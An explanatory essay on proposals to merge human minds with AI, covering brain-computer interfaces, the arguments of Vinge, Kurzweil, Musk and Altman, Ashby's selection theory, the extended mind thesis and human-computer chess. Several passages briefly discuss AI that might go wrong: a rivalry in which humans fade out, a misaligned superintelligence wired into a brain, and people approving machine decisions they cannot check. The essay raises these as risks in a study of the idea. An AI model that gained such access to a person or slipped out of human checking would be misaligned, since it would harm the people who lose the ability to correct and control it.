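# Merging humans with AI: whether superintelligence could extend the human mind as vehicles extend the body

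## What would it mean for people to merge with AI?

Merging with AI is the proposal that people could join their minds to artificial intelligence closely enough to share its powers, instead of using it from outside or falling behind it. Technologists have discussed the idea since at least the early 1990s, and its supporters often compare it to using a vehicle. A car or a plane multiplies what a human body can do, while the traveller stays in charge and remains the same person. On this view, an AI joined to the brain would extend a person's thinking in the same way.

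The stakes are highest with superintelligence, a mind that far exceeds the best human minds in nearly every field. Most people who talk about building one imagine a separate machine. In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, the mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge (1993) drew attention to another route, which he called intelligence amplification, the use of technology to increase what a person can think or solve. Writing and pocket calculators do this in a small way. A merger would be the extreme case, a lasting union in which a person's biological brain and an AI work as one thinker.

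Popular accounts often call a person merged with AI a cyborg, but Clynes and Kline (1960) coined the word in *Cyborgs and Space* with astronauts in mind. They meant an organism with added components that extend its self-regulation, so that it can live in a new environment without having to think about it. An astronaut who must keep checking and adjusting equipment to stay alive becomes a slave to the machine, they argued, whereas a cyborg's equipment would run unconsciously and leave the mind free to explore. One early example was a rat with a small pump under its skin that injected chemicals at a slow, steady rate without any attention from the rat. Today the word is used more widely for any living being with built-in artificial parts that respond to its body or brain, including a patient whose pacemaker adjusts to her heartbeat. The astronaut of 1960 is more like the driver of a car than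 a merged mind, because the equipment supports the body, while proposals to merge with AI would make the machine part of the thinking itself.

### How closely person and machine could join

In the loosest form of joining, a person asks an AI a question, reads the answer and decides what to do with it. She can also hand a whole job to an AI agent, a system that pursues a goal over many steps without instructions for each one. Both are ordinary at the end of 2026. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, was willing to count even this as merging. He wrote in his 2017 essay *The Merge* that people could put electrodes in their brains or could all become "really close friends with a chatbot". But friends remain two separate thinkers, so this is a weaker form of joining and not a merger.

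An assistant that is always present is a step closer to merging. In 1993 Vinge called for interfaces that would let people use computers and networks without sitting in one spot, and phones now do this. Companies also sell earbuds and glasses with AI in them. An assistant that shares a person's whole day, remembers years of it and offers help unasked is still mostly a design goal. Even with a perfect one, the user would have to take in information through the eyes and ears and give instructions by voice or hand. Ray Kurzweil, the inventor who did most to popularise the idea of merging, considers this the main obstacle. In *AI visionary Ray Kurzweil is joining a Silicon Valley startup*, Oreskovic (2026) reports that Kurzweil described phones and other external devices as a barrier that slows people's access to the power of AI.

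A brain-computer interface, or BCI, cuts out part of the detour. A BCI is any device that reads signals from the brain, sends signals into it, or does both. The best-known maker is Neuralink, which Elon Musk founded in 2016, and its first user was Noland Arbaugh, a man paralysed from the neck down. Vance's LIFE magazine profile *The Merge*, which shares its title with Altman's essay, describes Arbaugh's surgery in January 2024. A surgeon removed a circular piece of his skull, and a robot sewed fine electrode threads into his motor cortex, a region that directs movement. Arbaugh moves a cursor by thinking about where he wants it to go.

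Implants that read the brain are now well into human testing. In late November 2026, the US Food and Drug Administration allowed Neuralink to start a pivotal trial, as Dent (2026) reported in *Neuralink receives FDA approval for 'pivotal' brain implant trial in ALS patients*. A company can base a request for approval on this kind of late-stage trial. Neuralink reports more than 30 participants so far. The implant remains experimental, since permission to run a trial is not approval of the device, as Silverman (2026) points out in *Elon Musk’s Neuralink Moves Toward Implanting Computer Chips in Human Brain*.

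A month earlier Neuralink had connected one of these implants to an AI agent. Its engineers spent 72 hours at the home of a man who had lost his speech, and Tesla Mag's *Neuralink : privé de parole, il téléphone de nouveau à sa femme* describes what they built. The man thinks the words "Hey Neuralink", followed by a task. Software decodes the words from his brain activity, and an agent running on Grok, the AI model from Musk's xAI, carries out the task on a computer. He also telephoned his wife with a synthetic voice. One participant has tried these prototypes, and Neuralink has published no detailed figures for their speed, accuracy or reliability, according to Chip.pl's *Neuralink połączył mózg człowieka ze sztuczną inteligencją. Pacjent zaczął nią sterować* (2026).

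This is a large gain for someone who cannot speak or type, but only a small step towards merger. The agent gets a command much as it would from a keyboard and does the work elsewhere, and the man learns the result by looking or listening. Vance's claim that Arbaugh would have AI "fused right into his brain" overstates what the device does. The electrodes pick up signals in the brain, and any AI that acts on them runs on a computer outside it.

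For a person and an AI to think as one, signals would have to travel both ways, so the implant would also have to write to the brain. Cochlear implants already send signals to the auditory nerve, and deep-brain stimulators reduce the tremor of Parkinson's disease. Neuralink plans an implant to restore some sight, and its *Clinical Trials* (2026) lists the human trial as upcoming, after a first implant in a blind cat. Subsense, the start-up that Kurzweil joined as an adviser in September 2026, wants to avoid surgery. Its users would inhale charged nanoparticles through the nose, and a cap with magnetic coils would steer the particles to stimulate or read neurons. Oreskovic found the company doing preclinical work, some of it on mice, and showing visitors a non-working mock-up of the cap. All these devices deal with sensation, movement or the general activity of a brain region. An implant that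 would deliver an AI's conclusion as the user's own thought exists only as a proposal.

A stranger design uses living cells. Neuralink's present threads displace brain tissue as they go in. A patent the company received on 17 November 2026 describes a way to avoid this, in which surgeons would lay neurons grown outside the body on the surface of the cortex. The cells would grow into the brain, and the device would read them with a camera or electrodes and write to them with light, according to Inside BCI's *Neuralink is granted a US patent on a brain interface* (2026). The patent is not evidence that the design works in people.

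That design adds tissue without removing any. The closest proposed merger would go further, gradually replacing the brain's own tissue with artificial parts while the person goes on living and thinking. Its limit is uploading, in which a computer runs a copy of the brain's organisation and no biological brain remains. Neither is close to clinical use. The word "merge" also starts to fit poorly at this end of the range, because a union needs two parts and the human part has gone. What remains might be the person in a new form or a machine with her memories.

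### Who proposes merging, and on what grounds

Vinge's essay is still one of the most careful arguments for merging with AI, partly because his own reasoning led him to give up some of his hopes for it. He expected greater-than-human intelligence within thirty years and said he would be surprised if it came before 2005 or after 2030. It could come from computers that "wake up", from large networks together with their users, from interfaces so intimate that their users count as superhuman, or from biological improvement of the brain. He thought amplifying human intelligence was probably the easier route. He reasoned that evolution has already solved the hardest problems in building a mind, so it should be simpler to build on people than to work out what people are and then make machines that are all of that. He suggested the process had already begun, since a person with a doctorate and a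 good workstation could probably get the top score on any written intelligence test of the time. He recommended modest projects, including chess tournaments open to teams of people and computers.

Vinge also distinguished two kinds of superintelligence. A "weakly" superhuman mind would think like a human but much faster, while a "strongly" superhuman mind would differ in kind. He suggested that a dog's mind running very fast for a thousand years might never arrive at a human insight. In the vehicle comparison, a car offers the first sort of improvement, because it takes the driver along roads she could have walked, but sooner. If AI only sped up human thought, people would still fall short of what Vinge thought superintelligence would really be.

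Vinge had hoped that amplifying human intelligence would be clearly safer than building a separate machine, but by the end of the essay he could not say that it was. One informal reviewer warned him that amplifying individuals would create "a rather sinister elite". Vinge added that humans evolved to treat competition as deadly, and that a creature built from scratch might be gentler than an amplified human.

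Kurzweil sounds more optimistic. In *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), he predicted that the singularity, his term for the point at which technology carries people beyond the limits of their biology, would come in 2045. His case for merging rests more on ambition than on danger. "The whole point of humans is to go to greater frontiers," he said at the Subsense event that Oreskovic covered, and he sees merging the smartphone with the brain as the next one.

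In interviews over the past decade, Musk has described the mind as having layers, including the limbic system, which he associates with drives and emotions, and the cortex, which plans and reasons. In his account, phones and computers form a third, digital layer, and since nearly everyone carries one, nearly everyone is already a cyborg who lacks only a fast connection. This stretches the word "cyborg", because a phone is not built into the body and responds to thumbs and voices. But it shows that Musk sees an implant as a way to speed up the connection people already have with their devices. His motive is defensive, and the Bloomberg columnist Parmy Olson describes his aim as ensuring that humans can keep pace with superintelligent systems that might one day go wrong.

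Altman shares the worry but frames it as a rivalry between species. In *The Merge* he reasons that two species will come into conflict if both want to be dominant and only one can be, so people should want "one team" whose members care about each other's well-being. He calls a merger "probably our best-case scenario". In the alternative he describes, humans serve as the start-up program for digital intelligence and then fade into a side branch of evolution. In 2017 he thought the merge had already been under way for a few years. As evidence, he wrote that phones tell people what to do and when, feeds determine how they feel, and search engines decide what they think, and that he himself had a very hard time resisting. Altman offers this as the opening stage of the good outcome, yet it describes people losing some command over themselves to systems that nobody fully understands, rather than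 controlling those systems as a driver controls a vehicle.

In *We're not in the merge*, Hudson (2017) replied that he was fairly sure the merge had not begun, and pointed out the essay's hidden assumption that the machines will want to bring people along. Altman has kept his view of the pace, writing in a later post that "the merge happens slowly", as TechRadar's *We are past the event horizon* reports. He has since co-founded Merge Labs, a company that works on brain interfaces. But his public language has grown milder. In May 2026 he wrote that OpenAI wants to build "tools to augment and elevate people", which The Nation (2026) contrasts with the 2017 essay. Such tools fit the vehicle comparison well, whereas the essay had talked about designing humanity's descendants.

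The most recent prominent statement came from D. Scott Phoenix, a technology entrepreneur, at the TED conference in Vancouver in April 2026. According to a news account carried by the Center for Genetics and Society (2026), Phoenix told audience members that a colleague would get a brain chip before they did, and that they would hold out for a while, as they had with the smartphone, but eventually give in. "The advantages of integration will be hard to compete with," he said. He called the merger of humans and AI "the next major transition". Biologists use that phrase for times when separate living things combined into a larger one, as when an early cell took in the bacterium whose descendants now supply energy to animal and plant cells. TED's summary of Phoenix, in *Why humans should merge with AI*, gives his advice as "eat the AI".

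Vinge had appealed to the same kind of biology, which is a better analogy for a merger than a car is, because the partners become one organism. It is also less comforting, because the bacterium that moved into the cell lost most of its genes over time and can no longer live outside it. In Phoenix's slogan, people are the cell that does the eating, but the biology doesn't settle whether they would be the cell or the bacterium.

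### Three claims that need separate support

Proponents tend to conflate three claims: that merging will happen, that people need it to survive, and that it would be good. A person can accept any one of these without the others. For example, she might expect people to merge with AI but dread it, or want to merge herself but believe that humanity could manage well without it.

The case that merging will happen rests mostly on competition. Vinge held that every advance in automation brings such an advantage that banning it only ensures that someone else gets there first. Altman wrote that science eventually achieves whatever physics permits, and Phoenix described the same competitive pressure in an office. These are good reasons to think that people will adopt an implant that gives them an edge, but they don't show that such an implant will exist. Neuralink's trials enrol people with paralysis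 or severe speech loss, and the device restores some of what most people can already do. Phoenix's story also leaves out AI that works without a person attached. If an agent alone does the job as well as an agent joined to an employee's brain, the employer has little reason to want the implant, and the employee is under pressure to compete with the agent or find other work. The forecast therefore depends on ability, particularly on what the human part would still contribute. It also depends on what counts as a merger. If friendship with a chatbot does, the forecast has already come true and we can learn little from it about superintelligence.

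The claim that people must merge with AI to survive implies that the other defences will fail. One of those is alignment, the work of making an AI pursue what its designers or users intend. Another is limiting how far AI goes, which Hyperdimensional's *Humanity's Next Leap* rejects because effective limits would take an unprecedented amount of government surveillance and coercion. The essay argues that society will probably take its chances with AI, and that people will then find it hard to keep their grasp on the world without further breakthroughs, including the faster fusion of human and machine. Even if the essay is right about limits, proponents of merging still have to show that fusion would keep humans in control. Connecting a superintelligent machine with the wrong goals to someone's cortex would not make it safe, and would give it a way into that person's brain. If the machine part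 did most of the thinking, the human part might approve its decisions without being able to check them. Musk's plan to keep pace therefore needs an account of who controls the joined mind, and Vinge's doubts about his own proposal show that even a human in full control would not reassure everybody else.

People disagree about whether merging would be good. Some want it for themselves or their families. Olson mentions that Alexandr Wang of Meta wants to put off having children until Neuralink or something similar is available. By contrast, Truthdig's *Sam Altman's Dangerous Singularity Delusions* argues that the outcome Altman considers good would mean the disappearance of the human species. This is a little unfair to Altman's essay, which presents a successful merge as the way to avoid fading out. The two sides disagree mainly about whether the resulting beings would still be us, and hardly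 at all about what would happen.

The same question is sharper for an individual, and Vinge raised it thirty years ago. In his most hopeful version of the future, humans become their own successors and need not die. He thought a mind that stayed the same size would resemble a tape on repeat after a few thousand years, so an immortal mind would have to grow. He asked what fellow-feeling a mind that had grown great enough could have, looking back, with the person it used to be. He answered that the later being would be everything the original was and vastly more. A driver benefits from a journey because she is the one who arrives, and a person benefits from a merger only if she is the one who emerges from it.

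## Does AI extend the mind the way a car extends the body?

People have compared machines that help with thinking to machines that lift and carry since the early years of electronic computing. W. Ross Ashby, an English psychiatrist who helped to found cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines, made one of the most exact comparisons in *Design for an Intelligence Amplifier* (1956). He pointed out that when a job took great strength, the Romans could only look for a stronger slave or consider breeding one. The real advance came when Watt's steam engine put natural sources of power to work. Ashby thought his own society was repeating the Roman mistake with its social and economic problems by looking first for a genius. Intelligence tests had found few people with an IQ above 150 and nobody above 200. He proposed an amplifier instead, a device that would take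 in a little intelligence and give out a lot.

A workman of the 1950s had about a thousand horsepower available, while his own muscles supplied about a tenth of one. Ashby calculated that an intelligence amplifier with the same ratio would give its user an IQ of a million. That figure shouldn't be taken literally, because IQs don't add up the way horsepower does. Ten people with an IQ of 100 don't make one person with an IQ of 1,000. The mechanism of power amplification is a more useful comparison. A factory stoker with a shovel can keep every wheel turning, though this takes far more work than his muscles can do. The process has two stages, neither of which creates energy. He lifts coal into the furnace, and the coal then drives the machinery by releasing far more energy than he spent lifting it.

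Ashby admitted that this is not strictly amplification. In *An Introduction to Cybernetics* (1956), he wrote that a crane operator lifts a heavy load by calling on "King Coal" for help, and that the basic amplifier is a boy who can lift big weights because his father lifts them for him. The crane's designer knows that the operator's strength has not grown, but the dock manager can ignore this because the ships get loaded. Most talk of AI extending the mind likewise considers only the results. To find out whether the extended thinking still belongs to the user, we need to look at what produces it, as the designer would.

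Four years later, in *Man-Computer Symbiosis*, the psychologist J. C. R. Licklider (1960) proposed a closer partnership than this. He began with the machines of the past, in which the operator supplied "the initiative, the direction, the integration, and the criterion" and the machinery extended first the arm and then the eye. He took the term for this arrangement, "mechanically extended man", from a 1954 paper by J. D. North of the aircraft maker Boulton Paul. The term describes a car driver very well. Licklider contrasted this arrangement with the large automated systems of his day, where people mostly did the jobs that engineers had failed to automate, and helped the machines more than the machines helped them.

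Licklider wanted a symbiosis, like that of the fig tree and the insect that pollinates it, which cannot live without each other. People would set the goals, form the hypotheses and judge the results, and computers would do the routine work. But he saw this human control as temporary. He wrote that people would set the goals "at least in the early years", and he was willing to concede that machines alone would dominate thinking in the distant future. He thought the partnership might last 10 years or 500.

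Douglas Engelbart, an engineer at the Stanford Research Institute, treated a person and their language, tools, methods and training as one system. He set out this view in a 1962 report, a version of which was published as *Conceptual Framework for the Augmentation of Man's Intellect* (1963). To show how much a tool matters, he fastened a pencil to a brick. Writing with it was slower and less precise, and anyone in a hurry had to write larger. He then asked how civilisation would have developed if people had never had a handier way to write. A pencil makes it practical to work through a long calculation or redraft an argument, so it affects what people think as well as how fast they think. Engelbart's view fits poorly with the car comparison, in which the driver stays the same while the vehicle improves.

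The best-known comparison came from Steve Jobs, the co-founder of Apple, who called the computer a bicycle for the mind. He liked to cite an article that ranked animals by the energy they used to travel a kilometre. The condor came first and humans came about a third of the way down, but a person on a bicycle easily beat the condor. A bicycle has no engine, so the rider still does all the work but goes farther for the same effort. The comparison fits a spreadsheet, which rearranges numbers as its user directs, better than it fits an AI that writes the whole report.

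The Nation's *The “Merge” With AI Has Already Begun* quotes Altman as writing in May 2026 that OpenAI wants to build tools to augment people, "not entities to replace them". He was distinguishing a tool, which needs a user, from an entity, which could do without one. An AI agent can be both, since the same agent can help an employee do her job and later do it without her.

### The argument from vehicles

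These images rest on an argument about who gets the credit. People credit a journey to the driver, although the engine supplies nearly all the power, because she chose the destination and steered. By the same reasoning, when an AI supplies the power to search, calculate and compose, and its user supplies the goal and the guidance, the resulting thought is the user's. A more powerful AI therefore makes her a more powerful thinker.

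The comparison with a car holds up well for power. In 1957 Licklider recorded how he spent his working hours and found that about 85 per cent of his "thinking" time went on getting into a position to think. He once spent several hours putting the results of six experiments into comparable form, then saw what he needed to know in a few seconds. A computer could have done the preparation and left the judgement to him. He was also embarrassed to notice that he chose what to attempt largely by how much clerical work it would take. With more power, he would have had more goals to choose from and would still have made the choice himself.

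The car analogy is harder to apply to destinations. A driver usually knows where she wants to go before setting out, but people often start thinking without a settled goal and find out what they want by working on the problem. Licklider quoted the mathematician Henri Poincaré as saying that the challenge is to find the question, not the answer, and he wanted computers to help people find their questions as well as answer them. A computer that did this would be helping its user choose a destination as well as reach it.

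Steering is the hardest part of the analogy to apply to thinking with AI. A driver steers by comparing where the car is heading with where she wants to go, and correcting the difference. In thinking, this means checking whether an argument holds, whether the evidence bears on the question and whether the answer is the kind she wanted. These checks get harder as the AI gets better, because the person has to judge work that she could not have done herself. A driver can also tell from a road sign that she has reached Edinburgh, but someone who asks a question far beyond her understanding may not recognise the right answer when she gets it.

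The comparison therefore breaks down over the separation between engine and driver. A car multiplies physical power, so its engine can become a thousand times stronger without doing any of the driver's job. An AI works on thinking, which includes choosing ends and judging routes. Anything that amplifies thinking in general will also amplify the driver's thinking or take it over.

A defender of the comparison can reply that people have never chosen their goals alone. They get them from parents, friends and books, judge them with borrowed ideas, and rightly call the results their own. So outside influence on a goal doesn't make it someone else's. The defender might add that a merged mind with better judgement would choose better goals. That may be true, but the vehicle comparison was reassuring because the driver stayed the same while the engine became more powerful, and in this case the driver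 changes too. Someone who claims that the improved judgement would still be the driver's needs a different argument.

It also matters which vehicle people have in mind.

| Vehicle | Who picks the destination | Who picks the route and steers | Nearest use of AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driven car | The traveller | The traveller | A search tool whose results the user works through herself |
| Taxi | The traveller | The taxi driver | An agent that carries out a task she gives it |
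| Self-driving car that also proposes the destination | The car, with her consent | The car | An assistant that suggests goals, pursues them and reports back |

A taxi passenger gets where she wanted to go without driving there. Likewise, a person whose agent solves a problem has the solution but hasn't solved the problem herself, which is fine if a solution is all she needs. Proponents of merging promise more than that. They say the person herself would think with the power of a superintelligence. A car that proposes destinations leaves its passenger only the right to refuse. If each suggestion is pleasant, she may approve every trip and still end up with a life she never chose as a whole.

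### Intelligence as selection

Ashby's theory of intelligence can be used to measure how much of the steering a person does. He held that solving a problem means selecting from possible answers, which are easy to produce. By his estimate, if the collisions of molecules in a cubic centimetre of air are read in a suitable code, one particular equation appears more than a hundred thousand times a second. A doodling child could write it too, but would write false equations just as readily. The child becomes a mathematician by learning to leave out the false ones, and Ashby thought this same ability to discard is what makes a genius remarkable.

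Selection can be measured in bits. Choosing among *N* options takes log₂ *N* bits, so choosing between two takes one. Ashby imagined choosing between two plumbers, which takes one bit. His secretary then finds the chosen plumber's number among 50,000 in the directory, which takes 15.6 bits. His one-bit choice has determined a much larger selection, so his power to select has grown in the same sense as the stoker's power to turn wheels.

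Ashby showed that the total selection can never exceed the sum of the separate selections, so the extra bits have to come from somewhere. Picking one card from a pack of 52 takes 5.7 bits, so someone who has narrowed the pack by 2 bits and then by 3 still needs another 0.7. In his everyday example, a husband and wife are buying a car. He decides that it must cost less than £1,000 and leaves the rest to her, and if she can't choose between the last two models, she can toss a coin.

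Suppose a woman asks an AI agent to book her a holiday, choosing from 32 cities, 32 dates, 32 hotels and 32 plans for the week. There are 1,048,576 possible holidays, so picking one takes 20 bits of information. She says "Lisbon", which supplies 5 bits and leaves 32,768 holidays that fit her instruction. The agent books one of these, so the other 15 bits came from something other than her instruction.

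The date could come from her calendar, which shows only one free week. She didn't mention it, but those 5 bits reflect her life, and she would have picked the same date herself. The hotel could come from what most travellers book, or from a commission that the agent's maker receives. The software could pick the plan for the week at random from those it scores equally. In that case, only 10 of the 20 bits reflect her wishes or circumstances. She may still enjoy the holiday, but she can't tell from the finished booking which bits those are.

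If she had also asked for the cheapest room, finding the hotel would still take 5 bits from a price list she never saw, but her criterion would have settled the choice. Likewise, the name Green determines the plumber's number, and anyone can check it. A person can therefore supply very few of the bits and remain in control, as long as her instruction and the facts together settle everything she cares about. The number of bits also doesn't reflect how much a choice matters. Picking Lisbon over 31 other cities takes as many bits as picking one of 32 identical rooms.

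Ashby's thermostat shows amplification at its best. Keeping a water bath at the right temperature might take 100 one-bit corrections a day, or 36,500 bits a year. If building the thermostat takes 1,000 bits of selection, the owner gets back about 36 times as much selection in a year as he put in. The rest comes from the temperature of the water and adds no aim that the owner doesn't already have.

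Ashby's more ambitious proposal is less reassuring. He wanted a machine that would find a form of social organisation with fewer than 100,000 people unemployed, fewer than ten violent crimes a week and a minimum family income of £500 a year. A society under permanent curfew might meet all three conditions. The machine would reject arrangements until it found one that passed, so anything the conditions left out would depend on chance or on the machine's design. He also gave two everyday examples of choosing something that will do the choosing, a gardener who picks a sieve and company directors who appoint a personnel manager. Both fit his theory equally well, but a manager, unlike a sieve, may have favourites and ambitions.

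The better an intelligence amplifier is, the harder its results are to check. Principia Cybernetica Web's *Intelligence Amplification* defines its subject as a process that increases the power of appropriate selection beyond the intelligence of whatever controls it. Its example is a chess program that considers more alternatives than its programmer could and learns from its successes and failures. The programmer can't match the program's moves, but she can see that it plays well because the rules of chess determine who has won. No such rules settle what to do with a career or a country, so a user may be unable to check a machine that chooses far better than she does.

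This is the best reason proponents of merging have to want more than a chatbot. The woman's instruction left out much of what she wanted, and an AI with access to more of her memories and reactions could learn more of the rest from her. It might not need an implant, because an assistant can learn a lot from her past choices. Where she has no settled preference, a closer connection would give the AI nothing to read, so it would have to help her form one or form it for her.

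### If AI is not a vehicle

Some people who expect superintelligence reject the tool comparison and think AI is better understood as a new population. They imagine newcomers who are twice as good as humans at every skill, cost half as much, never sleep or age, don't need bodies and can copy themselves across the world in an instant. They argue that nobody would call such beings bicycles for the mind. On this view, humanity is the ancestor of AI, and merging with an AI would be more like getting married than buying a car.

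At the end of 2026, AI agents still get most of their tasks from people, so the picture of them as independent newcomers is premature. It also assumes that they would have interests of their own. But unlike the vehicle comparison, it shows that an AI can do useful work with nobody operating it, whereas a traditional car stays parked without a driver. Drivers had much of their authority over cars because cars once could not run without them.

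Shane Legg, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, notes that cranes lift more than people can and cars outrun them, and he sees no reason why intelligence should stop at the human level when strength and speed do not. Signals travel far faster in a computer than in a nerve, and a data centre can draw millions of times as much power as a brain. If a person merged with such a machine, the machine could add a great deal, but the human part might supply little of the combined intelligence.

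One reply to Legg is that a superintelligent AI would think as people do, only with more speed and memory, just as a crane lifts as an arm does, only with more force. This is close to what Vinge called a weakly superhuman mind. If the reply is right, a human could in principle follow any of the machine's reasoning, given enough time. But it assumes that people already use every kind of thinking there is, which nobody has shown. Even if it is right, a person who needed a year to follow one second of the machine's reasoning could not control it as a driver controls a car.

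Kevin Kelly, a technology writer and the founding editor of *Wired*, doubts that intelligence is a single thing that AI could amplify. In a 2017 essay, he argued that it is a mixture of many kinds of thinking, each with its own scale. A squirrel can remember where it put several thousand acorns for years, which no person could do, but this doesn't make squirrels smarter than people. Similarly, machines as a group beat any individual at running, lifting and cutting, but no single machine beats an average person at everything. Kelly also compared AI to flight. Inventors took inspiration from flapping wings but ended up with propellers on a fixed wing, a way of flying unknown in nature. He expected AI to think in equally foreign ways, and suggested that people might solve the hardest problems by inventing a new kind of thought and combining it with their own.

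Since Kelly wrote, general-purpose models have taken over many jobs that each used to need a separate program, which weakens his view that a mind built to do everything would lose to specialised ones. Superintelligence doesn't require a single scale either, because a mind could far exceed the best humans in nearly every field even if each field had its own measure. But his objection does count against Ashby's IQ of a million, and against any promise to multiply the mind as an engine multiplies strength. A merger would probably raise some abilities much more than others, so a person might gain perfect recall and instant calculation but have only her old judgement to control how she used them.

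### Could an AI be part of someone's mind?

In the argument from vehicles, AI is something outside the person. The philosophers Andy Clark and David Chalmers questioned that boundary in their 1998 paper *The Extended Mind*. They imagined Otto, a man with Alzheimer's disease who always carries a notebook in which he writes whatever he needs to remember. When he wants to visit the Museum of Modern Art in New York, he looks up the address in the notebook, while Inga, who has a normal memory, recalls it. Clark and Chalmers argued that the notebook does for Otto what memory does for Inga, so his belief about the address exists partly in the notebook. They concluded that things outside the skull can be literal parts of a person's mind, which is known as the extended mind thesis. If the thesis applies to AI, a person's steering could include an AI's judgement and still be her own.

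A useful resource must meet certain conditions to count as part of a person's mind. Erler and Müller (2025), in *AI as IA*, give the conditions that Clark set out in a later version of the extended mind thesis. The resource must be reliably available and regularly used, the person must accept what it provides more or less automatically, and the information must be easy to get when she needs it. Erler and Müller apply these conditions to Theodore, who has an AI moral adviser on his phone and always takes its advice without hesitation. They suggest that, on the extended mind thesis, one could say that Theodore reasons about ethics when the adviser does. They consider this defence vulnerable because it depends entirely on a controversial thesis.

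Theodore's unquestioning trust in his adviser also weakens the vehicle comparison. It helps the adviser meet Clark's conditions for being part of his mind, but it makes Theodore less like a driver, who gets credit for a journey because she watches the road and corrects the car. A defender could say that people check their own memories only rarely, when something seems wrong. That would help Theodore if he could tell when his adviser was wrong, but someone who has never worked through a moral problem without it may not be able to.

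Clark and Chalmers suggested that a person may also need to have consciously accepted the information at some earlier time, and that it must be stored because of that acceptance. Otto's notebook met this condition, though they were unsure whether it was necessary. Generative AI, which composes new text or images, often produces conclusions that the user has never considered. If earlier acceptance is necessary, an AI adviser is more like a trusted friend than like Otto's notebook. If it isn't, a trusted friend's beliefs might also be part of Theodore's mind. Clark and Chalmers were willing to allow this in principle, but it makes being part of someone's mind a much weaker guarantee that the thinking is his.

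Fred Adams and Ken Aizawa rejected the thesis in *The Bounds of Cognition* (2001), arguing that something can be closely connected to a person's thinking without being part of it. A thought in the brain, they said, has meaning without people having to agree on it, unlike the marks in a notebook. Human memory also has patterns that a notebook lacks, such as a tendency to retain the first and last items on a list.

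This objection works well against notebooks but less clearly against AI, which processes information in complicated ways of its own. Philosophers disagree about whether the states inside an AI mean anything apart from what people read into them. If they do, the case for calling the AI a thinker is stronger, but that wouldn't make it part of Theodore. As the machine part becomes more capable, some of Adams and Aizawa's objection no longer applies, but the machine also looks less like an extension and more like a second mind.

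In his 2025 article *Extending Minds with Generative AI*, Clark argued that people have always been hybrid thinkers who build outside resources into their thinking, and that AI continues this history. One of his examples is the board game Go. After AI programs surpassed the best human players, the players' own moves became more novel, which suggests that a machine can widen human thought as well as replace it. But the players studied what the programs did and then played by themselves, so the example is better evidence that AI can teach people than that it can become part of them. Clark also stressed that users must learn what to trust and when, which is sensible advice but moves away from the automatic acceptance in his earlier conditions.

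Erler and Müller define human enhancement as technology that improves someone's functioning beyond what is normal, or gives her a capability that people normally lack. A calculator doesn't make its user any better at mathematics, because it does the sum for her. They put this sort of help into a wider category, intellectual augmentation, which covers any improvement in a person's decisions or mental performance. Someone who studies a game with an AI and then beats stronger opponents alone has moved towards enhancement, whereas someone who passes on the program's moves has only augmented her results.

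Putting the AI in the brain would not settle which of these a person gets. An implant that delivered finished answers could still be doing the sum for her. But Erler and Müller think a paralysed patient who controls a computer by thought has arguably gained an ability beyond the normal one, even though the purpose is to restore an ordinary ability. By that standard, Arbaugh's implant already modestly enhances how he acts, though not how well he reasons.

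One test of whether a device enhances a person is to take it away and see what she can still do. A driver who gets out of her car walks no faster than before, and perhaps more slowly if she has given up walking, so the car has augmented her travel without enhancing her body. This test seems unfair to a permanent implant, since nobody judges a man's heart by switching off his pacemaker. For a lasting merger, it makes more sense to ask what the human part does while the device is running, and whether the person follows the reasoning or only receives the result. If AI extends the mind only as a car extends the body, a person could have superintelligent work done for her every day and be no more intelligent than she was before.

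## Does a person still add anything once the AI is better?

Chess has the longest record of what a person can add to a machine that already plays well. Garry Kasparov, the world champion who lost a match to IBM's computer Deep Blue in 1997, discussed that record in a 2010 essay for *The New York Review of Books*. After his defeat, some people had pointed out that footraces go on even though cars are faster. Kasparov called this analogy spurious because cars don't help anyone run faster, while chess computers had clearly affected how well people play.

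In 1998, in León, Spain, Garry Kasparov and the Bulgarian grandmaster Veselin Topalov played a match in which each could consult a chess program on a PC. Kasparov had beaten Topalov 4–0 at ordinary rapid chess a month before, but with the programs they drew 3–3. Both players could avoid tactical blunders, so Kasparov lost his advantage in calculation. The match suggested that a computer can even out a difference in skill between two people, but it didn't test whether a person with a computer could beat a computer alone.

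In 2005, the website Playchess held a "freestyle" tournament open to any combination of people and computers. Teams of people and computers beat even the strongest machines. Two versions of Hydra, a computer built specially for chess, went out before the quarter-finals, according to ChessBase's *Hydra misses the quarter-finals of Freestyle tournament* (2005). Several strong grandmasters entered with computers, but the winners were two American amateurs, Steven Cramton and Zackary Stephen, who used three computers. They were rated 1685 and 1398, according to ChessBase's *Dark horse ZackS wins Freestyle Chess Tournament* (2005), whereas grandmasters are usually rated about 2500 or more.

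Kasparov attributed the result to method. The amateurs were good at making their computers look deeply into positions, which made up for their opponents' faster machines and better understanding of chess. In his summary, "weak human + machine + better process" had beaten both a strong computer alone and a strong human with a machine and a worse process.

One tournament can't settle the matter, and lone computers soon did better. ChessBase's *Mission Control takes over in Freestyle Tournament* (2007) reports that a 32-processor machine called Mission Control, playing without human help, won the qualifying stage of the sixth freestyle event, which had 112 participants, in June 2007. But it came sixth in the final, according to Nickel's *Rajlich wins Sixth PAL/CSS Freestyle Tournament* (2007). The winner, Vasik Rajlich, played with his wife Iweta, an international master. He had written Rybka,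 one of the strongest chess programs of the time, so he knew unusually well when to distrust a program's moves.

*Freestyle Chess Versus Computers Alone*, a study by the computer scientist Kenneth Regan, covers many more games. Regan used a newer program, Stockfish 4, to compare 850 performances by freestyle teams between 2005 and 2008 with about as many by computers alone. Freestyle teams took 85 of the top 100 places when he ranked the performances by how often they matched Stockfish's preferred move, but computers did slightly better when he ranked them by the average size of their mistakes. Agreement with a later program is only an indirect sign of good play, so the study moderately supports the idea that people were still adding something in those years.

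### How the human advantage disappeared

The later history is clearest in correspondence chess, where players have days to think about each move and may use chess programs, called engines. Every serious entrant is therefore a human-computer team. Edwards (2023), in *USA's Jon Edwards Wins the ICCF World Championship*, insists that the best players don't let the computer choose their moves. In a 2017 game he moved a bishop to a square that engines had rejected because the move seemed to lose a knight. When he had the engines analyze the position four moves later, they found that White could win by sacrificing the bishop. Edwards had written a book about that kind of sacrifice, so he knew where to direct the analysis.

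But the final that made Edwards the 32nd world champion left little room for ideas like this. Only 17 of its 136 games had a winner, and the player who finished last lost 13 of those. Edwards won two games, tied on points with three other players and took the title on a tiebreak. In a second article, *Artificial intelligence and correspondence chess*, he admitted that one of his two wins came from a clerical error. He also wrote that engines based on neural networks had changed everything in the past two years. He thought people's main remaining hope might be to exploit small advantages through long, slow manoeuvres.

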